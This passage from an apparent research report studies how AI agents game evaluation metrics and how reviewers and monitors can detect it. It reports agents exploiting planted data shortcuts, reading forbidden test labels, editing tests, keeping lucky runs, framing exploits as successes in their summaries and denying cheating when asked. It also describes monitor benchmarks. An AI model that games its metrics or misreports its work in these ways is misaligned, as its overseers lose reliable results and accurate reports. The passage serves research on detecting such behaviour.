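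The same researchers tested the coefficient on 11 people who had studied or worked with reinforcement learning. The task was a small version of Hungry Thirsty. Participants read about the task, took a quiz, played the game themselves and reviewed an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories with video clips. They then saw two reward functions at a time and chose the one that better reflected the expert's preferences. Each person did this in four rounds with each of three displays:

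- the reward functions alone
- the reward functions with their alignment scores
- the reward functions with their scores and a chart of the two rankings

In the chart, a line joins each trajectory's place in the expert's ranking to its place in the reward function's ranking. Where two lines cross, the rankings put those two trajectories in opposite orders. A chart of the driving example would have one crossing, between the lines for the risky drive and the parked car.

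The researchers graded the choices by training learners on every reward function with three algorithms and a range of settings. The right choice was the reward function whose creatures stayed fed for longer.

| Display | Right choices | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions alone | 65% | 3.19 |
| With scores | 93% | 1.96 |
| With scores and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

With the reward functions alone, 55% of participants did no better than chance. Six people spent more time with this display than with the others and still made worse choices. Three others got every choice right using only the reward functions. On average, choices took about twice as long without the scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

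Eight of the 11 people liked the display with the chart best, and seven liked the reward functions alone least. The two who liked the plain score least said it combined too much into one number to be enough without a picture. One person who preferred the chart said it showed exactly which trajectories were out of line. The chart barely changed the share of right choices, but that share was already 93% with the plain score, which left little room for improvement. Seeing the disagreements might matter more in a harder task, or in one where a designer has to fix a reward function instead of choosing between two.

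The gain from 65% to 93% is large for such a small study, and each person used all three displays, so differences in skill affect the comparison less. How far this gain carries over to real projects is much less certain.

For one thing, the researchers produced the expert's ranking themselves instead of asking a human expert. They ranked the trajectories by the number of steps on which the creature was fed and used the same measure to mark the answers, so the ranking was as good as it could be. Someone who ignored the reward functions and picked the higher score would probably have done very well. The study therefore shows that people follow a reliable score, but it doesn't show that they would notice an unreliable one. Radiologists in the mammography experiment often followed wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system, and a score based on a careless ranking could mislead people in the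 same way.

Almost all of the study's comparisons also involved the same fault. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the worse reward function gave points for being hungry but not thirsty, the flaw that keeps a creature standing at the water. None of the better reward functions had this flaw. Most of the differences in outcome were extreme, with creatures fed for about 30 to 50 steps under one reward function and one or two under the other. We don't know how well the display works for subtler faults.

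Finally, one of the two reward functions was always better, and participants could not reject both. The 93% therefore does not measure how often people notice a bad reward function, and the study did not measure how often they reject a good one. A reviewer at work usually has one objective and has to decide whether it is good enough, which requires knowing how low a score should cause concern.

### Tuning a reward with the score

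Choosing between two finished reward functions is easier than writing one. In the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners set the reward function's eight weights themselves. This time the preferences came from a person, one of the researchers, who watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better landing in each. Participants saw a small sample of these pairs.

With the score, people's reward functions produced a landing on the pad in 63% of attempts (standard error 18 points), compared with 20% without it. The one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.042, and a two-sided test would have given about 0.08, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not strong. People with the score also reported about 30% less workload, but they changed the weights 44 times on average, only slightly less often than people without it.

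The group without the score could work it out themselves. For every pair of clips, the screen showed the total reward that each clip earned under the current weights, so participants could count how often the expert's favourite came out ahead. If the difference between the groups is real, much of the benefit came from doing this count for people after each change. Together with the complaint from the first study, this suggests that people find it hard to see whether a change has helped without a score, and hard to see what to change next without the list of pairs.

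Once the expert has judged the clips, software can also do the tuning. Muslimani and colleagues replaced the count of agreements with a smooth approximation that a standard optimiser could increase. Using all 148 judgements, this method found weights that led to a landing on the pad in 70% of attempts, about the same as people achieved with the score. The reward function that comes with Lunar Lander achieved 100%, so either the judgements lacked some of the information a designer needs or the method did not extract it.

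When an expert's judgement conflicts strongly with the learned reward, the method reduces that judgement's influence on the weights towards zero. This protects the result from the expert's slips. But the expert may have rejected a landing for a good reason that none of the eight features captures, in which case the conflict is evidence of a missing goal. A tool that learns from rankings should therefore list the judgements it could not fit, so that a reviewer can ask the expert about them.

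### How many judgements the score needs

People don't have time to rank a thousand trajectories. In the grid world, the researchers computed scores for 54 reward functions from small sets of trajectories and compared them with scores from a set of 1,200. The average correlation was 0.83 with 12 trajectories and 0.93 with 25. Ranking 12 trajectories gives 66 pairwise comparisons, so it is an efficient way to collect judgements.

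The trajectories have to differ, though. The researchers took four each from creatures that fed badly, moderately and well. If all 12 had come from well-trained creatures, the score might not have shown how a reward function evaluates a creature that never leaves the water.

A more realistic test gave a less encouraging answer. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used the coefficient inside an automated search, which makes their system the closest of these to AutoML. The aim was a driver for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that wins while racing fairly. In each of four rounds, the system worked as follows:

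1. A language model wrote ten reward functions.
2. The alignment score, where earlier rounds had supplied comparisons, picked the five that seemed best.
3. The system trained a driver on each of the five.
4. A model that can process video compared the drivers in pairs, and the system added these comparisons to the data for the score.
5. A person watched the winning driver and wrote comments for the next round.

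The score is useful here if it predicts which reward function will produce the better driver. Ma and colleagues tested this afterwards and found that its predictions were comfortably better than chance only with at least about 100 comparisons. Their search collected ten comparisons per round, so they concluded that the filter had probably contributed little.

The person's comments seem to have mattered more. In all ten runs with human comments, the final driver kept within set limits on collisions and time off the track. When a language model wrote the comments, only three of the ten final drivers did. A newer model might do better, since the study used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now outdated. The only human commentator was one of the researchers, and an ordinary user might do worse. Still, this is direct evidence that a person who watches one result per round can keep an automated search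 closer to a goal that is hard to put into numbers.

The experiment also suggests that disagreement between judges limits how high such scores can be. Human judges who compared the same pairs of drivers agreed with one another 79% of the time. At that rate, and without ties, a reward function that matched one judge perfectly would score only about 0.57 against another. A low score can therefore mean that the experts disagree, so a team should compare two experts' rankings before it concludes that the objective is wrong.

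### Choosing the cases that expose a fault

The score can reveal only faults that affect the sample behaviours, and a designer who hasn't thought of a problem is unlikely to include an example of it. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, let software choose the examples. Their method treats the designer's reward function as a clue to what the designer wants:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, M) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, R_{w^*}(\xi_{\tilde{w}, M})\big)$$

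Here $\tilde{w}$ is the set of weights that the designer wrote while looking at a road scene $M$, and $w^*$ is the set that expresses what the designer really wants. The best drive under the written weights is $\xi_{\tilde{w}, M}$, and $R_{w^*}$ is that drive's value under $w^*$. The number $\beta$ reflects how reliable the designer is. The formula means that designers tend to write weights that produce good driving in the scenes they have seen. Many values of $w^*$ remain possible, because different weights can lead to the same drive in an easy scene.

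The software then searches for a new scene where the designer's answer would rule out the most possibilities. Suppose two sets of weights differ only in how strongly they penalise driving close to other cars. On an empty road, the car drives the same way under both, so the designer's answer would not help the software choose between them. In a scene with a narrow gap, the car drives through under one set and waits under the other. The designer sees how the car behaves there under the current reward function and revises the function if necessary.

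He and Dragan tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. Over four rounds, new scenes were chosen by the method, by a rule that picked the most crowded roads, or at random. On scenes kept for testing, the rewards designed with the method led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and driving off the track. The crowding rule tended to produce similar scenes that earlier revisions had already dealt with. The method sometimes picked scenes that looked easy, including a nearly empty road where the car crashed into one of the only two other cars.

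In some of the scenes that the experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the seven rules the researchers used to count violations. In several of these, it narrowly missed another vehicle. An automatic test would have passed these drives, but a person watching them could tell that something was wrong. This is a good reason to spend reviewers' limited time watching a few well-chosen cases.

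The method needs a simulator and a large set of scenes that includes the kinds the car will meet in use. It also has to plan a drive for every combination of possible weights and candidate scenes, which becomes slow in complex tasks.

### Repairing a reward from comparisons

After finding a fault, the designer still has to fix it, and a manual fix can introduce another. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward function and learn a correction:

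$$\hat{r} = r_{\text{written}} + g$$

The correction $g$ starts at zero. The software trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on the current reward and shows its behaviour next to that of a reference policy, such as the one already in use. A person says which is better. The method is designed to leave the written reward unchanged where it ranks the two as the person does. Where the rankings differ, the method favours lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising it for the better one. This assumes that most reward hacking comes from a reward function that gives bad behaviour too much reward. The cycle then repeats with the corrected reward.

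Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this method on four simulated tasks with known faults in their reward functions. In one, a reward function for pandemic policy left out the political cost of lockdowns, so the trained policy kept strict rules even when few people were infected. In another, self-driving cars earned points for the average speed on a motorway and learned to block the slip road so that nobody could join. After two rounds of corrections, the method performed much better than every alternative in three tasks and about as well as the best alternative in the fourth. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four. It usually needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

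All the comparisons came from a simulation that used the true reward and occasionally made mistakes. Real people would find the job harder, because in one task, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, they would have to compare two complete records of 5,760 steps each. In that task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse again, so a repaired objective needs checking too.

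Comparing the trained policy with an ordinary one is useful even without the automatic repair. Two policies trained on the same faulty reward may share its fault, so a person who compares them may see nothing odd. The blocked slip road would be obvious next to an ordinary policy.

### An equivalent display for AutoML

An AutoML tool could ask users to rank a few sample results, then compare their ranking with the one the chosen metric gives. In a hypothetical version of the bank example, 100 of 1,000 customers would take out a deposit. The tool gives the marketing manager four possible lists of people to call, without showing each list's accuracy, and asks her to rank the lists.

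| List | Subscribers found | Wasted calls | Accuracy | Manager's rank | Rank by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 names | 80 | 120 | 86% | 1 | 3 |
| 50 names | 40 | 10 | 93% | 2 | 1 |
| 100 random names | 10 | 90 | 82% | 3 | 4 |
| No names | 0 | 0 | 90% | 4 | 2 |

The manager's and the metric's rankings agree on three pairs and differ on three, so the alignment score is 0. In two of the three disagreements, calling nobody scores higher on accuracy. A chart with crossing lines would show these disagreements before the search began, even to someone who had never heard of a confusion matrix.

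If the manager switched to the share of subscribers found, the score would rise to 1. But that metric would also rate a list of all 1,000 customers as perfect, just as the harsher crash penalty hid a remaining fault in the driving example. The samples should always include the extreme answers, such as calling nobody and calling everybody.

Like metric elicitation, ranking lists by these counts can't reveal a wrong label. To find one, the user would have to judge individual cases, as with the test cases in CoAutoML. At the hospital that predicted medical costs, a doctor could have ranked ten patients by need and compared that ranking with their order by recorded cost. Ten patients would probably have been too few to show that the problem affected Black patients more, since costs vary for many other reasons, but the comparison might have made the doctor question the label.

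He and Dragan's approach also has a counterpart in AutoML. A search produces many models with similar scores, and the tool could show the reviewer the cases on which the best of them disagree most. In the invented two-hospital example, a model that recognises the scanner and a model that detects pneumonia would disagree mainly about healthy patients at the first hospital and ill patients at the second. A doctor who looked at those X-rays could see which model was right, even without having suspected the scanner. But if all the leading models rely on the scanner, they will agree on these cases and the tool won't show them.

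## How often AI agents game the metric, and how visible it is

Classical AutoML tries a preset range of options and keeps whatever scores well, so it exploits a faulty objective without recognising the fault. An AI agent can inspect the data, notice the fault and write code to exploit it, then use the score after each attempt to check whether the code worked. It can therefore find faults that the person who set the metric never considered. The agent also writes the summary that its reviewer reads, and it can leave those faults out.

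Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The measurement of it closest to AutoML is *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), in which seven agents built models from tables that contained an optional shortcut. No human reviewers took part, so the experiment can't show how often people catch reward hacking, but it does show how often the agents took the shortcut and where a reviewer would have had to look to notice.

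### Three tables with a planted shortcut

Each agent received a training set and a public test set, and tried to get the best score on the public test set. A fixed evaluator scored each attempt. The researchers afterwards used a hidden third set to check whether the improvement was real. The agent's instructions closely followed those of Karpathy's autoresearch. The public test file included the correct answers, but the instructions forbade the agent to use them except through the evaluator.

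All the tables had 50 columns of numbers and came in three sizes, with 100, 10,000 or 100,000 rows. In the first task, many rows belong to the same *entity*, such as one customer or one device, and the value to predict is

$$y = \beta^{\top} x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is the row's 50 numbers, and $\beta^{\top} x$ is a weighted sum of them, which a model can learn. The offset $b_e$ is a fixed amount for entity $e$ that does not depend on the 50 numbers. For a customer, it might be how much more they usually spend than you would predict from the other columns.

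Each entity has four rows in the training set and one in the public test set. An agent can predict a test row by averaging the four training values for the same entity, which also captures the offset. The hidden set contains only new entities, so there are no training values to average.

We can work out how much this distorts the score. The researchers set the weighted sum to account for about 40% of the variance of $y$, the offset for 40% and the noise for 20%. If the standard deviation of $y$ is 1, the typical errors (root mean squared errors, or RMSE) are roughly as follows:

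| Model | Public test | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the weighted sum perfectly | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Averages each entity's training values | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last figure assumes that the lookup model predicts the overall average for an entity it has never seen. It scores much better than the weighted-sum model on the public test but is useless on new entities. An agent could also combine the two methods by adding each known entity's offset to the weighted sum. The combined model would do as well as the weighted-sum model on new entities, but its public score would still greatly overstate its performance on them.

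The second task removes the entity labels. Each public test row has four near-copies in the training set with the same value of $y$, so an agent that copies the value from the most similar training row gets an error of zero. Part of $y$ is noise unrelated to the columns, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so a model that doesn't exploit the near-copies cannot have an expected error below 0.8.

In the third task, the columns are random numbers and each label is a coin flip, so the right response is to report that the data contain no signal. An agent can still raise its public score by trying many models and keeping the one that happens to score highest. When the dataset has 100 rows, the public test has only 20, and the best of 16 models that guess at random will get about 70% of them right on average. With 20,000 test rows, the best of 16 would get only about 50.6%.

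### How often the agents took the shortcut

Prasad and colleagues ran each agent 180 times, ten times for each combination of task, table size and instructions (of which there were two versions). Two language models judged each run from its code, log, summary and scores on both tests. Averaged over the two judges, 57.1% of runs involved reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copies task and 16.3% on the coin-flip task.

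Both judges belonged to model families that were also being tested, which might have made them lenient, but a third judge from an unrelated family gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%. The first two judges agreed on 93.6% of all runs. They agreed least on the coin-flip task, where one found reward hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%, so the figure for that task is the least certain.

In the first two tasks, an agent could use the shortcut without breaking any of the basic instructions, because the shortcut needed only the training data. These rates therefore don't measure disobedience. The basic version of the entity task mis-specified the objective, because it didn't tell the agent that the model would have to handle new entities. If a shop wants forecasts for its existing customers, averaging each customer's past spending is sensible, and the model would fail only if the shop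 used it on new customers.

In the coin-flip task the bias is in the opposite direction, so the 16.3% understates how often agents broke the rules. Agents frequently read the forbidden test labels and used them to choose between models, but the judges did not count this as reward hacking if the submitted model showed no trace of it and scored close to chance on hidden data.

Reward hacking was most common in the smallest tables, at 70.7% with 100 rows, and fell to 47.9% with 100,000 rows. With 100 rows, the near-copy table contains only 20 distinct cases, far too few to estimate 50 weights, so copying is almost the only method that appears to work. The rate did not fall with table size in the entity task. The researchers suggest that larger tables make an honest model easier to fit, but that agents keep taking the shortcut where it is still the easiest way to get a high score.

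How often agents cheat also depends on the type of project. In preliminary trials, Prasad and colleagues ran Karpathy's original autoresearch task with several agents and saw no clear cheating, even when they told the agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results. In another set-up, agents had to improve a language model's score on a benchmark. After the researchers removed the rules that forbade particular cheats, agents cheated in four of five runs, in several cases by training on the test questions. One explanation they offer is that autoresearch gives the agent an endless supply of small, legitimate improvements to try.

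### Written rules against it

The second set of instructions added a rule that a better score did not count if it seemed to depend on leakage, duplication, entity overlap or a similar shortcut. An agent that suspected this had to drop the approach and report the problem in its summary. The shortcuts listed in the rule matched those in the first two tasks almost exactly.

| Agent | Reward hacking without the rule | With the rule |
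|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The average fell by only 6.2 points, and GPT-5.4 accounts for most of that drop. DeepSeek's rise may be chance. Kimi's rate is low partly because 99 of its 178 judged runs logged no experiments. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8%.

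Asking for more reflection did not help either. In a smaller trial with four of the agents, the researchers also had the agents label each experiment valid, invalid or unsure and give a reason, and told them never to keep one they had marked invalid. Among runs that logged any experiments, 56.3% involved reward hacking, compared with 55.6% without the labels.

The rule had a more useful effect on what the agents wrote. Among matched pairs of runs that involved reward hacking both with and without the rule, the agent explicitly questioned its own method in 9.7% of runs without the rule and 26.5% of runs with it. The agent still submitted the bad model, but a careful reader had a better chance of noticing the problem.

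Other tests give mixed results on whether instructions reduce gaming. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 table from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and also 80% after adding "Please do not cheat." It was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended.

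A precise definition worked much better in a small chess experiment. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that the test measured "your ability" to play chess, and left a chess engine available. The model used the engine in all 20 attempts without mentioning this in its final output. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, it used the engine in none of five attempts. The vague instruction had apparently led the model to use the engine. In BaitBench, most agents kept using the shortcut even after a rule had named it. The chess model is much newer, which may explain part of the difference. Hoang's definition is also easier to apply than a rule that requires the agent to recognise a statistical leak.

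### The gap between public and hidden scores

The shortcuts did not work on the hidden data, so the clearest sign of reward hacking was a hidden score far below the public one.

| Measure | Judged to be reward hacking | Median drop in quality | Runs that did worse on hidden data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (coin flips) | Yes | 0.250 | 96.3% |
| Accuracy (coin flips) | No | 0.005 | 69.4% |
| Error (the other two tasks) | Yes | 1.005 | 100.0% |
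| Error (the other two tasks) | No | 0.012 | 72.4% |

A drop of 0.250 means accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. Since no model can beat 50% on fresh coin flips except by luck, the typical hacked run must have reported about 75%. Most honest runs also did slightly worse on the hidden data, so a drop alone is weak evidence of hacking, and a reviewer has to look at its size.

How big a drop should cause concern depends on the number of rows. If both tests have 20 rows, a model that guesses at random will score at least 25 points lower on the second about 8% of the time. With 20,000 rows in each, this will practically never happen.

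The table also makes the separation look cleaner than it is. The judges saw the hidden scores and were told to treat a large drop as a sign of reward hacking, so their labels partly depend on the numbers they appear to explain. Prasad and colleagues call the comparison a check on coherence rather than independent validation.

A company can measure the same gap without a judge, but only if its hidden data differ from the public data in a way that exposes the shortcut. A random sample of rows from the entity task would mostly contain customers who also appear in the training set, so it would only confirm the public score, as the held-out X-rays did in the two-hospital example. The reviewer has to hold out every row for some customers instead, and to see why, they need to know that the bank wants predictions for new customers.

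### What the code, the log and the agent's own words showed

Both judges found reward hacking in 681 runs. Prasad and colleagues looked at where the evidence for it lay.

| Where the evidence appeared | Runs, out of 681 |
|---|---|
| The submitted code, according to at least one judge | 409 (60%) |
| The agent's own prose, which named the shortcut or questioned the method | 404 (59%) |
| The agent's own prose, which explicitly questioned the method | 113 (17%) |

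When the exploit was visible in the code, the lines the judges cited made up a median of 8.7% of the file. In the other 272 runs, neither judge classified the exploit as directly visible in the code, so a reviewer who read every line might have found nothing wrong.

One reason is that many exploits are also accepted methods. A nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar training rows, is a standard textbook method, and only someone who knows that the table is full of near-copies would see that it is copying answers. In the coin-flip task, all 41 agreed cases depended on evidence from the run log. An agent could test many models against the public labels and submit the one that scored best, and the submitted file would contain an ordinary model with no record of the search.

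Reading the log takes longer, since skimming the last few entries would miss much of the evidence. The steps that the two language-model judges cited covered a median of 31% of the run, and 52% in the coin-flip cases. These figures don't measure how often reviewers catch shortcuts. The judges knew which shortcuts to look for, and a person without that warning would probably find less.

The agents' summaries are informative but easy to misread. In 291 of the 681 runs, the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a success. For example, it might report that averaging each entity's past values gave by far the lowest error, which describes the fault accurately but makes it sound like a good result. In another 225 runs, the agent mentioned only general worries about overfitting, which could appear in almost any report on a model.

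Agents also differed a good deal in how they described their hacked runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned its method in 35% of its hacked runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1% and described the shortcut as a success in 78%. A reviewer who is used to an agent that reports doubts could therefore be badly misled when a different agent reports none.

An agent's reasoning can reveal more than its report. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that evaluates the result. According to the paper's conference page, 72% of the hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought, the text in which a model works towards its next step. Many of these rationales presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

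Asking the agent whether it cheated is less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit to cheating when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### Rates for current agents

The agents in BaitBench date from early 2026 and are several versions behind. The most current rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the full range of these rates.

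| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the leading models mean little, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

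The two tests are too different for their results to show that the best agents have gone from cheating in most runs to hardly ever cheating. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary jobs and counts actions such as tampering with a scorer or crossing a boundary. In one example from Faisal, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. BaitBench counts submitted models whose scores do not hold up, including some whose code is clean and whose agent broke no rule. An agent could have learned never to touch another team's files and still average a customer's past values whenever that lowers the error.

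The same model can cheat at very different rates on different tests. GPT-5.4 hacked 50.0% of its BaitBench runs, but it attempted to cheat in only 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to a Chinese news report, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026). AISI counts an action as cheating only if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, and it describes its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. Running the current agents on BaitBench would show whether they have improved at this kind of work.

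In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so even a low rate may not carry over to harder work. Agents also cheated more after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026), where they worked from a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% did. Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, with 34% of agents cheating afterwards. Agents that share an experiment log could therefore cheat much more often than tests of single agents suggest.

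### What a reviewer can tell from the score and the summary

A reviewer who receives only the final score and the agent's summary can still catch some faults. If the summary says that the model averages each customer's past values, the bank's marketing manager can object, without reading any code, that new customers have none. An error of zero should worry anyone who knows that the outcome is partly random. In both cases the reviewer knows a fact about the real goal or the data that isn't in the summary.

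A reviewer learns very little from the fact that an agent admits no problem. Suppose 100 of 200 runs involve reward hacking, and agents question their own method in 17 of those 100 and in none of the sound runs. Reward hacking is still present in 83 of the 183 runs where the agent raises no doubts, so the lack of doubts lowers the chance of a problem only from 50% to about 45%. If agents sometimes raise doubts about sound models too, the reduction is even smaller.

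A high score can even be a bad sign when it is the best of many runs. Suppose only 1% of runs exploit a fault, but those runs always score higher than the rest. A company that launches one agent has a 1% chance of getting a model that exploits the fault. If it launches ten and keeps the one with the best score, the chance is about 10%, and with a hundred it is about 63%. So an agent that rarely games the metric can still produce a misleading winner, and someone who sees only the winner can't tell how many runs it was chosen from.

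The reviewer also cannot tell whether the agent used forbidden labels to choose its model, how many attempts it made before one scored well, or how the model would do on new customers. A score of 75% looks the same whether the model found a real signal or was predicting coin flips. The reviewer can check the first two in the run log if it is complete, and so far agents do not seem to have tampered with such records effectively. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists five cases in which the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review, but none in which an agent effectively erased the evidence from its logs. Testing how the model would do on new customers requires data that the agent has never seen.

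## What helps people review models built by AI agents

### Recomputing the result

The most direct way to check an agent's model is to compute a new score rather than rely on the agent's own. METR (2026) did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR had six language models work on the contest's code as agents, spending up to $10,000 per agent run. Even the weakest agents recorded progress. METR then re-ran every version with a recorded improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, because training times vary from run to run and these agents had only kept lucky results. The two strongest models still showed real gains, about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

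After seeing agents cheat on earlier versions of the task, METR also put the timer and the final test in files that the agents couldn't edit. The agents' code had to output its raw predictions, and METR's program calculated the score from those. Agents could no longer report an invented time or result.

Recomputing the score on new data can also reveal a leak, provided that the agent hasn't seen the data. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to predict how mutations affect proteins and withheld the test data. But the data came from a public benchmark, and the agent downloaded them despite an instruction not to. A rival system also retrieved the benchmark's answers from the internet, and the researchers dropped it from the comparison. A bank can avoid this problem more easily by testing the model on sales calls made after the agent finished, since those records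 didn't exist during the search.

Recomputing a score on the same metric can't reveal what the metric leaves out. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a now outdated model, passed the project maintainers' tests on 38% of a set of software tasks. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand and found none ready to use. It estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each one.

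### Three automatic alarms

Re-running an agent's work takes time, so it would help to know which results need it. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, compared three cheap alarms. They gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems and left most of the test cases in a file that the agents could read and edit. An agent could therefore copy the answers into its program or change the tests. The alarms were:

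- **Hidden tests.** The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to a maximum of ten. A program that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one set off the alarm.
- **File-edit detection.** Any change to the test files, including deletion, set off the alarm.
- **An AI judge.** A language model read the problem and the final program and decided whether the agent had cheated.

The researchers then reviewed the 14 programs flagged by hidden tests themselves. Seven were cases of reward hacking, three used a crude shortcut that happened to work on the visible tests, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Each of these four failed only one hidden test.

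Judging by the paper's tables, the hidden tests missed about as many hacks as they caught. Some of the missed programs also passed the hidden tests. Others failed even the visible tests, so no gap between their visible and hidden test scores revealed the hack. A failed attempt to cheat still matters to a reviewer because the same agent may succeed next time.

File-edit detection flagged six programs, all from Gemini 2.5 Pro and all correct. In five cases the agent had deleted the test script after passing, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth it had altered the script, which the researchers counted as reward hacking. File-edit detection can't catch copied answers, because copying leaves the test files unchanged.

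The AI judges did best. GPT-5 examined 308 programs, flagged 12 and missed two hacks. Only about a dozen programs contained a hack, so its three false flags made up a quarter of the total, even though it flagged only about 1% of the honest programs.

Four of its five mistakes came from nine ambiguous problems, whose tests rejected some correct answers or were wrong. Each agent also cheated on two to four of these nine problems, but on at most three of the other 145. On some of the nine, an agent could hardly pass the tests without cheating. A faulty objective can therefore encourage cheating and make it harder to say what counts as cheating.

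These figures probably overstate the judges' accuracy. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 cases and spot-checked some of the rest, so they may have missed hacks that were not flagged. The programs were also short. They report that on METR's longer tasks, automatic detection missed the same share of hacks (about 17%) but wrongly flagged 4.6% of runs without hacking. METR found hacking in 2.3% of GPT-5's runs. At those rates, only about 30% of flags would be correct.

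### Monitors that point to the suspicious step

Flagging a whole run doesn't help a reviewer much if they then have to read a million characters of log to find the problem. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI monitors can identify the exact command at fault. Its benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 logs of agents doing machine-learning research. The median log has 264 commands, of which one is at fault.

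In 41 of the logs, the agent cheated on its own. The researchers made the other 128 by having a language model insert cheating commands into honest logs and adjust the later outputs to match. Typical cheating includes adding the test data to the training data, or reporting the best version of a model when the task required the last one. Both look normal to someone who doesn't know the task's rules.

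The monitors' main score is F1, which combines precision ($P$, the share of flags that are correct) with recall ($R$, another name for the catch rate):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Li and colleagues computed precision, recall and F1 for each log, as percentages, and averaged each one across logs. If a log has one faulty command and a monitor flags it along with two that are not faulty, precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. If the monitor flags only commands that are not faulty, F1 is 0.

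| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6 | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

For someone relying on the flags, precision and recall are more informative than the F1 of 64.9, which does not mean that the monitor is right 65% of the time. With Claude Opus 5, about three in ten flags are wrong, which adds little work if the reviewer has a handful of commands to check instead of 264. Missed commands are more serious, because when a log has only one faulty command, missing it means missing the cheating completely. If recall in such logs is close to the average, a reviewer who reads only the flagged commands will miss the cheating in roughly one in four of those logs.

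F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so it may be the wrong metric for this job. GPT-5.6 Sol scores well below Muse Wonder on F1 but finds more of the faulty commands. A reviewer with time to dismiss some false alarms might reasonably prefer GPT-5.6 Sol.

Every log in HackBench contains a hack, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often a monitor flags an honest run. A reviewer would need to know that rate, since most runs at work may be honest. The natural hacks may also be easier than average to find, because Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for candidates, and any hacks it overlooked probably never entered the benchmark.

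Reviewers can sometimes find the problem by reading the agent's own reports. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes four incidents in which research agents gamed their scores. In two of them, the agents had described the exploit in their reports before the operator noticed it in the scores, but in the other two they had not.

### AI critics of the written report

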